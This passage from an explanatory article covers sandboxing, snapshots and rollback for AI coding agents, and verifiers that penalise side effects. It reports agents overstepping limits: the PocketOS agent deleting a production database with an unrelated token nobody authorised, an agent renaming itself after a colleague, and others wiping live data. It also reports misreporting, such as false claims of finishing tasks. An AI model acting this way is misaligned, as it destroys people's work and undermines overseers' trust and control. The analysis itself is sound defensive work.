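Separate computers also mean that nobody has to clean up after a failed attempt. Embiricos told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* that the night before the launch, an engineer described to Codex an animation bug that had held the team up for hours, and ran the task four times. Three attempts failed and the fourth fixed the bug.

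If Codex learned its habits in similar containers, those habits would be appropriate in its cloud version. OpenAI's documents don't quite establish that it did. The addendum says that the model trained on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments", which could include containers like the product's among others. Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview states that OpenAI used identical containerized environments for training and production, but this is an investor's paraphrase and a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's own account.

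According to the addendum, early versions of Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, so OpenAI trained the model in altered and synthetic environments where, for instance, the container lacked a file the task required. On a synthetic test set, the model then correctly said it couldn't complete the task in 85 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent. This suggests that at least some of the training environments resembled the product's containers closely enough to reproduce their faults.

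### Going back in the middle of a task

A fresh container protects the user from the agent, but if the agent ruins its copy after an hour of good work, it loses that work. Snapshots taken along the way let it return to an earlier point, though this is difficult because a working environment consists of more than files.

Suppose the agent starts the project's web server to test a change. The server loads the code into memory when it starts. The agent edits the code, restarts the server, rejects the change and restores the old files without restarting the server again. The server is still running the new code, so the next test compares a page from the discarded version with what the restored version should produce. The agent may spend a long time looking for a bug that isn't in any file.

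Restoring only memory causes the opposite problem. The server returns to its earlier state, but the files it reads keep their later changes. Dong and colleagues point out that common agent frameworks get this wrong by resetting the repository with Git, which leaves running programs unchanged. Without a saved copy of memory, the reliable way to recover is to restore the original files, restart everything and repeat each earlier command. This took an average of 14.2 seconds in their tests. Copying the files took 4 per cent of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its commands.

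The DeltaBox system saves an agent's files and memory together, after the agent has finished an action and while the model is choosing the next one. It saves the files by making the current writable layer read-only and putting an empty writable layer on top. It saves the memory with a Linux operation called a fork, which creates a second process that shares the first one's memory until either changes it. DeltaBox freezes the second process and keeps it as a template. To return to a saved state, it stops the current process, switches to the old set of layers and forks the template. It also writes the memory to disk in the background, in case it later has to drop the template to save space.

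Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on a 96-core server, using recorded attempts to repair bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with E2B and CubeSandbox, two systems that snapshot whole virtual machines, and ran both on their own hardware.

| System | Average time to take a snapshot | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms, hidden while the model is thinking | 1.9 ms |

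Snapshots and restores took 41.5 per cent of total running time with E2B and 46.3 per cent with CubeSandbox. With DeltaBox, runs took only 1 to 2 per cent longer than the model and the commands would have taken alone.

These runs were an extreme case because the agents used tree search, which tries many alternative sequences of actions and constantly returns to earlier points. An average run included about 26 snapshots and 28 restores. Someone who restores a copy once, after a mistake, won't notice a half-second delay. DeltaBox's speed matters more for search and for training, where it can start 64 rollouts from one prepared environment in about 5 milliseconds or less each.

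DeltaBox also saves less state than its competitors in one respect. It restores the task's repository and the agent's processes, but not other files in the virtual machine. If an agent deleted the machine's home directory, the damage would stay inside the machine, but rolling back wouldn't repair it.

### The agent's own memory of what it did

After a restore, the model's context, the text it reads before choosing each action, can also be out of date. It records earlier commands and their results, so it may describe edits that no longer exist.

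*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns the context and the project's files to the same earlier moment, then adds a note from the agent about what it tried and why it failed. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state. The researchers then let the model rewind, with and without each part of the system.

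| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and context, and keep a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind files and keep a note, but leave the context | 65.9% |
| Rewind files and context without a note | 51.2% |
| Rewind context and keep a note, but leave the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding. The agent lost its record of what it had changed but still had to work with the results.

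One task shows how this helps with side effects. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and build a catalogue of image files without altering six that had been deliberately damaged. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini used a wrong setting, and the catalogue program replaced all six with valid images. When the agent could only continue from there, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it started again from scratch, it recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, it made the same mistake, returned to the point just before the mistake, and finished the task.

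Zhuang and colleagues designed this benchmark themselves, and it includes many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, so it probably favours a system that can undo them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks from other researchers, the success rate rose from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. AgentRewind restores only files in the project folder, so it doesn't solve the problem of the running web server.

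### What the protection costs

To be able to undo any command, a user needs a snapshot before each one, and the overhead depends mainly on how much each snapshot copies. Yan (2025) tried the simplest method in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*. His prototype runs harmless commands such as `git status` directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. For anything else, it copies the whole project folder, runs the command and restores the copy if the command fails.

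With a folder of about 250 megabytes, installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports the extra 1.82 seconds as a 14.5 per cent overhead, but it is about 39 per cent of 4.69 seconds. A 14.5 per cent overhead would imply a baseline of about 12.6 seconds, which he doesn't report.

The prototype has a more serious weakness as protection for a colleague, because it restores the folder only when a command ends with an error. It did so after all 20 failed commands in the tests. But when `git reset --hard` destroys somebody's work, it normally ends without an error. Unless the command is on the blocked list, the prototype would treat it as a success and delete the only copy of the lost edits.

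Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, copies much less. It runs the agent in a container stored on ZFS. To take a snapshot, it freezes the container, saves the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, takes a ZFS snapshot of the files and resumes the container. This usually happens while the model is choosing its next action, so the agent loses little time.

Linux marks the parts of a program's memory that have changed, but it marks all of a newly restored program's memory as changed, so the next snapshot would normally save all of it again. Planarian keeps that snapshot small by clearing the marks before the restored program resumes.

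Guo and colleagues recorded the commands that agents running GPT-5.6 Luna used on two sets of tasks. They then replayed the same commands without snapshots, with Planarian, and with a system that saved the container's full memory and all its file changes each time.

| Tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench | 1% | 20% |
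| 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym | Less than 3% | 59% |

In the system-administration tasks, a snapshot followed every command. The two task sets are small, and the low overhead figures depend partly on the model being slow, which leaves time to take snapshots while waiting for its next command. If an agent sends several commands without pausing, there is no such waiting time. This happened in a separate test on 50 database tasks, where the total overhead was 3 per cent, including the work of recording how to reverse each database change.

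### The case for disposable copies

The strongest practical argument for disposable copies is that the people who need protection can set them up themselves. Most teams use a model that another company trained. They can't retrain it or inspect what it learned, but they can create a worktree before starting the agent. Neon's hook works with any agent that can use a worktree as its workspace, because the hook changes only the folder and its settings.

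Copies also protect against mistakes that nobody predicted. A list of forbidden commands works only if its author thought of the right ones, and training works only as far as the model generalizes from the situations it was trained on. Few people would have prepared for Sol confusing a temporary home directory with the real one, but in a cloud container the real one would have been disposable too.

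A disposable copy also limits the damage an agent can do. If the agent can write only to the copy, the most it can destroy is the copy and any work in it that nobody has accepted yet, even if somebody has tricked the agent with malicious instructions. The limit doesn't cover anything the agent can reach outside the copy, such as a mail server.

Copies can be worth their cost even if accidents are rare. If a copy costs $c$ in extra time and would prevent a loss of $L$, it pays for itself when the probability of that loss in a single task is greater than

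$$p = \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an agent's task takes an hour and snapshots add 3 per cent, or 1.8 minutes. If an accident would destroy eight hours of a colleague's work, the snapshots save time overall when accidents happen more than about once in 270 tasks. A worktree and a database branch take perhaps two seconds to create, so they save time when accidents happen more than about once in 14,000 tasks.

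This calculation leaves out the time people spend reviewing and merging the agent's work, which could easily exceed both figures. But many teams already review changes before accepting them, so for them a copy adds little work beyond the set-up.

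## What a disposable copy does not protect

A worktree and a database branch protect only the files and rows they duplicate. An email the agent sends from inside the worktree still arrives, and an agent that finds the password to the live database can still use it. People can also do damage by restoring an old copy over newer work or deleting a copy that somebody still needed.

### Requests that have already gone out

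In the running example, suppose the agent decides the failing test needs a bigger computer. It rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider, runs the test there and gets the same failure. The user rejects the attempt and deletes the worktree and the database branch. The rented machine keeps running, and the team keeps paying for it, because deleting a folder doesn't notify the provider. Yan uses a similar example to explain a limit of his prototype, which restores the project folder after a failed command. To undo the rental, the rollback would also have to send the provider a shutdown request.

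Restoring an agent from an earlier snapshot can cause further harm. If the snapshot predates a purchase, the restored agent has no record of it and may make it again. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that agents restored by current rollback frameworks can repeat actions this way, including payments.

Payment services usually prevent duplicate charges with a key, an identifier that the paying program attaches to each payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't charge again. An ordinary program can retry safely because it stores the request and resends it with the same key. A restored agent's model writes the request again, and if the wording changes, a key computed from the text changes too. A request for "two 27-inch monitors" and one for "27-inch monitor, quantity 2" would get different keys, and the team would pay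 twice. A harness can reduce this risk by logging each outgoing request and its result somewhere that a restore doesn't touch, then showing the log to the restored agent. According to Wang and colleagues, agent frameworks often keep no such record.

They also had Claude read 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share a task, find the earliest error that led to each failure, and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before that error would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These are one model's judgements, and most of the runs involved answering questions rather than changing shared systems, so the results don't show how often external effects make a restore insufficient.

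One run that Wang and colleagues describe does involve an external effect. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then asked a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's files and memory would not undo the name change, because the name is stored on the chat server.

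### Compensating actions

Somebody can still change that account's name back. This is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an effect no snapshot can roll back. It usually depends on information recorded in advance, in this case the account's old name.

Guo and colleagues automate this in Planarian, their system for taking snapshots of an agent's container. The agent's requests to a remote database go through a proxy, a program that sits between the two. Suppose the agent wants to run this statement:

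```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE status = 'test';
```

The proxy first saves the rows that the statement will affect. It then carries out the deletion and records the keys of the affected rows. All three steps form a single transaction, so the deletion can't take effect unless the database also keeps the record. To undo a deletion or a change, the proxy writes the saved values back. To undo an insertion, it deletes the rows whose keys it recorded.

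If the agent has made changes $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ since a snapshot, the proxy undoes them by applying their compensations in reverse:

$$c_n, c_{n-1}, \dots, c_1$$

The order in which the proxy undoes changes matters when one change builds on another. Suppose the agent changed a customer's status from "active" to "test" and then deleted every customer marked "test". Starting with the latest change, the proxy restores the customer's row with the status "test" and then changes the status back to "active". If it started with the earliest change instead, it would try to correct a row that was still deleted and then restore that row with the wrong status.

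Planarian rejects any change to a remote service that its proxy can't compensate. This is safe but restrictive. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard database language, so a calendar or a cloud provider would need its own rules, and an agent whose job includes sending email couldn't send any.

Many compensations undo only part of an effect. Shutting down a rented machine stops further charges but doesn't refund the hours already used. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient may already have acted on it. For effects like these, the useful safeguard is for the harness to hold messages and purchases in a queue until someone approves them. Guo and colleagues note that people can cancel an effect during such a delay but not after its release.

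A compensation can also do harm if other people have changed the data in the meantime. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent can read or write, but that isn't true of a team's shared database. If the agent changes a price from 30 to 60 and someone else then corrects it to 45, writing back the saved 30 erases the correction.

### The PocketOS deletion

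In April 2026, an agent that was supposed to be working in a staging environment deleted a company's live database. A staging environment is a separate version of a system where developers test changes before customers receive them, and it serves much the same purpose as a disposable copy.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the incident, when nobody yet knew whether the data was recoverable. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway, though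 nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for other operations too. The agent sent a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database. Crane wrote that Railway also stored the volume's backups there, so they were deleted too.

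PocketOS restored its newest remaining backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, staff at rental offices had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, an outside payment company, was still billing them.

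Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib 2026, ABC News). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Leib's article implies that the deletion happened on Saturday, but Crane's account and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page put it on Friday.

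*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by its employee Abdelwahab, contradicts Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited, so each one had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS had the broadest kind. Crane also believed that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps another set at a different site in case a data centre fails.

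A token restricted to the staging environment should not have worked on the production database, but PocketOS may well have needed this token to reach production, because it used the token to manage web domains, presumably including those its customers visited. Apart from a scheme for outside apps, the levels that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and Crane asks hosting companies to offer tokens restricted in this way.

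Let $K$ be the set of credentials the agent can find, $W(k)$ everything that credential $k$ allows it to change, and $L$ the live state. A copy protects the live state only if

$$\left(\bigcup_{k \in K} W(k)\right) \cap L = \emptyset$$

In words, no credential the agent can read may allow it to change live state. $K$ includes every key and password the agent can read, even those nobody meant it to use. At PocketOS, one forgotten token violated this condition. Neon's worktree script also violates it by copying the key to the whole database project into the agent's folder.

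When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not it is true. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted concerns Git commands such as a hard reset and doesn't mention hosting providers. Crane's broader conclusion, that written instructions can't be the only safeguard, is sound whatever caused the deletion.

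Before the incident, Railway let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but only if they made it through the web dashboard. Requests that programs sent directly, including the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and now also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have given him time to undo the deletion.

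Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the agent in April used a token it had found in a file, and the new connection doesn't stop an agent from doing that again if it can find another such token.

The incident ended well mainly because of the off-site backups. A backup on the same volume as the data can undo a bad edit, but it is lost if somebody deletes the volume. The same is true of snapshots that sandboxes keep on their own disks. At least one backup has to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach, and the people who rely on it need to know it exists. Railway had a usable backup all along, but 30 hours after the deletion it still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible.

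### Undoing one change and keeping the next

By the time Railway recovered Friday's data, PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup, and its customers were trying to fill the gaps. Replacing that backup with Friday's database would have erased anything they had entered since. The same thing can happen on the shared development server. If the agent does damage at nine, a colleague edits other files until noon, and someone then restores the eight o'clock snapshot, the restore erases the colleague's edits along with the damage.

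Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested how well three methods can undo one change while keeping a later one. Their agents change their own harness, for example by editing settings, adding tools or inserting a step into the chain of programs that handles each request. In each of 300 tasks, a first change $m_1$ altered the harness, a second and legitimate change $m_2$ followed, and an undo $u_1$ then tried to reverse only the first. The undo succeeded if the effects of $m_1$ were gone, the effects of $m_2$ remained, and nothing else had changed. If $s$ is the starting state, the result should be the one that $m_2$ alone would have produced:

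$$u_1(m_2(m_1(s))) = m_2(s)$$

A full snapshot saves the entire state before $m_1$ and later restores all of it. An effect-scoped snapshot saves and restores only the values that $m_1$ touched. With EvoUndo, a language model specifies which earlier values to record and writes a small recovery program that uses them. Sah and colleagues ran each task twice, once with $m_2$ changing a different part of the harness from $m_1$ and once with $m_2$ changing another item in the same part.

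| Method | Successes when the later change was elsewhere | Successes when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Effect-scoped snapshot | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the definition of success. A full restore returns everything to the state before $m_2$, so $m_2$ always disappears. Full snapshots still work well for a private copy, where nobody else has made a later change.

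The drop from 300 to 159 is more informative. If a snapshot saves a whole list because the agent changed one item, restoring the list also removes an item that somebody added later. Similarly, if an agent edits line 10 of a file and a colleague then edits line 40, restoring the file erases the colleague's edit. For committed files, `git revert` creates a new commit that reverses an earlier one and keeps later commits. If the changes overlap, it stops so that a person can decide what to keep. Uncommitted edits and most databases lack this protection.

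EvoUndo did worse than the simpler effect-scoped snapshot in both versions of the test, and it never succeeded on a task where the snapshot failed. Sah and colleagues acknowledge this. They intend EvoUndo for changes that can't be undone just by restoring saved values, but they haven't shown that it does better on those changes.

They found that models often write faulty undo instructions. The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted 600 tasks and made 478 useful changes to the harness, but in 197 of those (41 per cent) its method for undoing the change failed. An undo has to work from different starting points. For example, if the agent sets a timeout to 60 seconds, the undo must restore the old value, or delete the setting if it didn't exist before.

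The model then got up to four attempts to repair each faulty undo, with feedback from the program that checked it. It repaired none of the 197 when the available undo operations covered only settings, prompts, tools and request routing. When Sah and colleagues added operations for ordered lists, files, network connections and a few other things, it repaired 180. So in most of these failures, the model had lacked an operation that could express the undo. Developers who let an agent change something should also give it a way to reverse that change.

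Checking an undo more thoroughly can reduce the number of successful repairs. In a later experiment with 300 new tasks, testing each undo from 2 starting states gave a false positive rate of 16.8 per cent, where a false positive is a recovery program that passed the check but later failed in other states. Testing from 20 starting states gave no false positives, but the share of tasks with a successful repair fell from 49.7 to 35.0 per cent.

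A shared server is a harder case than any of these tests. The saved states held about a kilobyte each, the changes came one after another, and the model of the harness included no outside services. With both files and databases, it would still help for the program to check, before undoing a change, that the current value is the one the agent left. If the agent changed a price to 60 and it is still 60, the program restores the old value. If a colleague has since changed it to 45, the program stops and prompts for a decision.

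### Taking the original for a copy

An agent can also destroy live data because it treats the original as disposable. This seems to have happened at PocketOS, if the agent's explanation is right, and in the GPT-5.6 Sol cases where the agent deleted a user's real home directory instead of a temporary one.

In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported a similar mistake by Claude Opus 5 in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame,' an AI said of its mistake"; Antipov, 2026). The article relies on one developer's Reddit post, and nobody appears to have confirmed the story independently.

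The developer had connected Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the Prisma database toolkit that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma can do this by emptying a scratch database, called the shadow database, and rebuilding the structure there from the project's migration files. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database.

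Prisma reset all 22 tables. The project lost its user records, its reviews and almost 130 records about the tools it listed. The migration files were out of date and didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared entirely. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild and refill part of the site.

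Antipov describes this as confusing production with a test database. That may be right, but the command alone doesn't show it. The agent might have known that the database was live but not that Prisma would empty it. Better labels would help with the first mistake but not the second.

Changing the agent's permissions would deal with both. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human confirmation for commands that change a database's structure. If the agent had used a read-only account for the live database, the same command would have produced an error. A filter that looks for words such as `DROP` in the agent's commands would probably have missed it, because the agent ran a comparison command that caused Prisma to do the deleting.

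A team can also mark its copies. The script that creates a database branch could add a table that exists only in copies, and the program that empties databases could be set to run only if it finds that table. This is safer than relying on a warning label in production, which somebody may have forgotten to add, because a missing marker stops the deletion.

The PocketOS and Opus 5 incidents both fit the theory that agents trained in disposable containers learn to treat systems as expendable, but neither incident tests it.

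### Work that exists only in the copy

A disposable copy can come to hold valuable live state while its name and location stay the same. A developer may send a client a link to a test version of a website, and the client may start entering real comments there. An agent may spend two days on a repair in a worktree and never commit it. A cleanup script that deletes every worktree older than a day would then delete the repair.

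GPT-5.6 Sol may have caused a loss of this kind when it force-removed worktrees during a cleanup. To save work before a copy is deleted, an agent can commit its changes to a branch and push them to another machine after each stage of the task, which takes a few seconds. The cleanup script can leave out Git's force option. Hosting companies can hold deleted copies for a day or two, as Railway now does with volumes.

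The agent's own memory is a related problem because it is often stored outside the copy. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys systems that keep preferences, task records, credentials and lessons from earlier sessions and use them to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a worktree and saves a note that `git reset --hard` is a quick way to recover from a failed attempt. Deleting the worktree doesn't delete the note. A week later, the agent may read it while working in a folder that contains a colleague's uncommitted edits, which the command would discard. Ding and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which an agent reuses a procedure from one successful run where it no longer fits.

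Tools for reversing such changes are scarce. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and related subjects and found that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census, so it can't show how common rollback is in commercial products.

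The harness has to record which session produced each saved item, so that a user who rejects the agent's work in a worktree can also delete the notes from that session, including any bad lessons. Without that record, someone would have to read the agent's whole memory and guess which notes came from the rejected attempt.

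## Scoring what an agent leaves behind

When an agent works without a disposable copy, people depend on the agent's own behaviour, which developers can improve while still training it in throwaway containers. If the verifier checks everything the agent changed before the container is reset, and deducts points for changes the agent shouldn't have made, the agent can learn caution even though the files themselves are disposable.

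The verifier can score external effects if the environment simulates them. In a simulated office, sending an email adds a row to a table, and the verifier can read that table before the reset.

### A penalty for the lost edits

Take the four attempts at the colleague's repository again. This time the verifier saves a list of the colleague's uncommitted changes before the agent starts. When the agent stops, it runs the failing test as before and then checks whether those changes are still in the files. The reward for rollout $i$ becomes

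$$R_i = T_i - \lambda D_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the task reward, $D_i$ is 1 if the colleague's edits are gone and 0 if they are intact, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the developer sets $\lambda$ to 1, the same as the task reward.

| Rollout | Task reward | Penalty | Total | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | +1 |
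| Destructive success | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | +1 |
| Careful failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Plain failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |

The mean is now 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the update reinforces only the careful success and makes `git reset --hard` less likely. `git status` becomes more likely overall because its advantage is +1.73 in one rollout and −0.58 in another. Previously, its two advantages cancelled out.

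The penalty also works when the shortcut succeeds more often. In the larger group, where 5 of 10 careful rollouts and 8 of 10 destructive ones repaired the bug, the careful rollouts now average +0.61 and the destructive ones −0.61. With success rates $p_c$ and $p_d$, the careful approach leads by

$$\frac{p_c - p_d + \lambda}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $p_d - p_c$, which is 0.3 in this group. The penalty only has to outweigh the extra success that the shortcut brings, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how much a day of somebody's work is worth.

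An agent can't learn care from a damage penalty if it never finishes a careful attempt. If the developer stops every rollout after 12 steps and the careful repair needs 14, the careful rollout gets 0. The destructive rollout that succeeds gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the two failed rollouts also get 0. All four rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from the group. A developer who adds a damage penalty may therefore have to allow longer rollouts as well.

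### Comparing the whole database

The verifier in this example looks for one kind of damage that the developer had in mind. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used a check that needs no such list. Their benchmark puts an agent in charge of customer service for a simulated shop or airline, with a language model playing the customer. Each task comes with a hidden record of the database changes that a correct agent would make. At the end, a program compares the agent's database with the one those changes produce. The reward is

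$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only if the two databases are identical, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

In one task, the only correct change is to return a water bottle and refund a particular credit card. The agent may look up any number of orders. If it also cancels an unrelated order, the databases differ and the reward is 0, even though nobody wrote a test for that cancellation.

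This strictness requires tasks with only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's preferences in enough detail to rule out alternatives, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Programming tasks rarely have only one correct outcome, because most bugs have many valid fixes. For the colleague's repository, a verifier could compare the files that the repair has no reason to touch and use the tests to check the rest.

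An agent can also behave badly and still leave a matching database. For example, it could return the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids, and still get full reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes a similar criticism of final-state checks in general.

### Tests for collateral damage

AppWorld, another benchmark from 2024, accepts more than one correct outcome. Its agents operate simulated everyday apps, and each task has tests that check what changed in the apps' databases. The tests for one payment task check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing payment requests. The tests miss any damage that their author did not anticipate.

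In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for damage that these verifiers miss. He took correct solutions, introduced one error into each by hand, and ran the verifier on the result. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. But when he repeated the last change in each of 48 correct runs, 39 still passed. In 33 of the 39, the repetition added nothing to AppWorld's count of database changes, so it was probably harmless. In the other 6, it had an effect that nobody had asked for.

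Three of the 6 came from the payment task, in which the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich sent one of them twice, so one coworker was asked to pay twice. The tests match each new request to an expected share by recipient, which merges the duplicate with the original, and no test counts the requests. After he added a test that counts them, and a similar test to a music queue task, the verifier rejected all 6 faulty runs and still passed the 6 correct ones.

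He found a different fault in WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Its form verifier checks the fields that the task mentions and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any others. The script stores its warning in the page, so the warning is lost when the form is submitted and a new page loads. When the verifier ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which a field the task didn't mention had changed. When it ran after every field, it caught many of these changes but still missed those to text fields and links to other records if the agent filled them in last.

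Abrich chose his errors after reading the verifiers' code, so these numbers don't measure how often agents exploit the gaps. But in AppWorld's own baseline results, 29 failed runs did make the same payment-request call twice.

The gaps matter for training because developers use the same tests as rewards. Abrich identifies three reinforcement-learning methods that train on AppWorld's 90 training tasks, including the dinner task. All three would give the duplicate request full reward, so training wouldn't correct duplicates, though it wouldn't push the agent towards them either.

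Partial credit weakens even a working test. One of the three methods, in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards the fraction of tests passed during training, although its evaluation requires passing all of them. Suppose the colleague's repository has eight tests, one of which checks for the lost edits. The careful success passes all eight, the destructive success passes seven, and each failure passes four.

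| Rollout | Fraction passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 1.000 | +1.26 |
| Destructive success | 0.875 | +0.70 |
| Careful failure | 0.500 | −0.98 |
| Plain failure | 0.500 | −0.98 |

The verifier detects the damage, but the update still reinforces `git reset --hard`, because an agent that loses a day of somebody's work fails only one test in eight and scores higher than the rollouts that repaired nothing. All-or-nothing scoring avoids this by giving the destructive rollout 0. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which also trains an agent on AppWorld, reports results this way, counting a task as complete only if the final state passes every test.

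### From benchmarks to training environments

Since then, developers have used both kinds of check in environments that resemble offices. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak et al., 2026) simulates a company with 164 database tables and has 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources and IT support. For each task, a specialist wrote database queries that check whether the agent reached the goal, kept the records consistent, respected permissions and avoided other side effects. The queries check an average of 5.3 conditions per task. This is expensive, at about $100 a task for design, checks and review.

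Other developers have adapted the *EnterpriseOps-Gym* benchmark. Vibrant Labs' *ITSMBench* uses its databases and tools for 53 IT-support tasks. The company has also released these tasks for Prime Intellect and NeMo Gym, two platforms for reinforcement-learning environments. The verifier replays the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's, record by record. Structured fields must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text means the same thing. In one run, the agent's conversation with the user was flawless, and only the database comparison revealed that it had registered a new employee's laptop at the wrong site.

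Full comparisons also supply rewards in published training runs. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), part of the reward depends on whether the final state of the simulated system matches the correct one. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines a state comparison with two other terms:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

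$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how closely the agent's tool calls match a reference sequence, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes long sequences. The length penalty could discourage caution, because an agent that checks for other people's changes before acting makes an extra call. If the reference sequence doesn't include that call, the agent may also lose points on $R_{\text{traj}}$.

Uber's engineers use a simpler test. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment for customer-support agents whose verifier counts the records of each kind at the start and end of a rollout. An unexpected extra record reveals a side effect. This test would catch AppWorld's duplicate payment request, but not a wrong edit to an existing record, because the count stays the same. Arora and colleagues wanted more than an outcome reward because the agent had misrepresented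 a constraint in about 40 per cent of the episodes that reward reinforced. They don't report whether training with the additional checks reduced that figure.

Writing checks by hand limits the number of environments, so *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 simulated services with their tasks and verifiers. The verification code compares the database before and after each rollout and reports the differences relevant to the task. A language model then reads the report and the agent's actions and sets the reward. The researchers trained agents with three versions of the verifier and tested them on external tool-use benchmarks. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

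| Verifier used in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the agent's actions only | 55.5 | 26.4 |
| Code compares the databases | 60.0 | 29.6 |
| Language model reads both | 65.9 | 33.5 |

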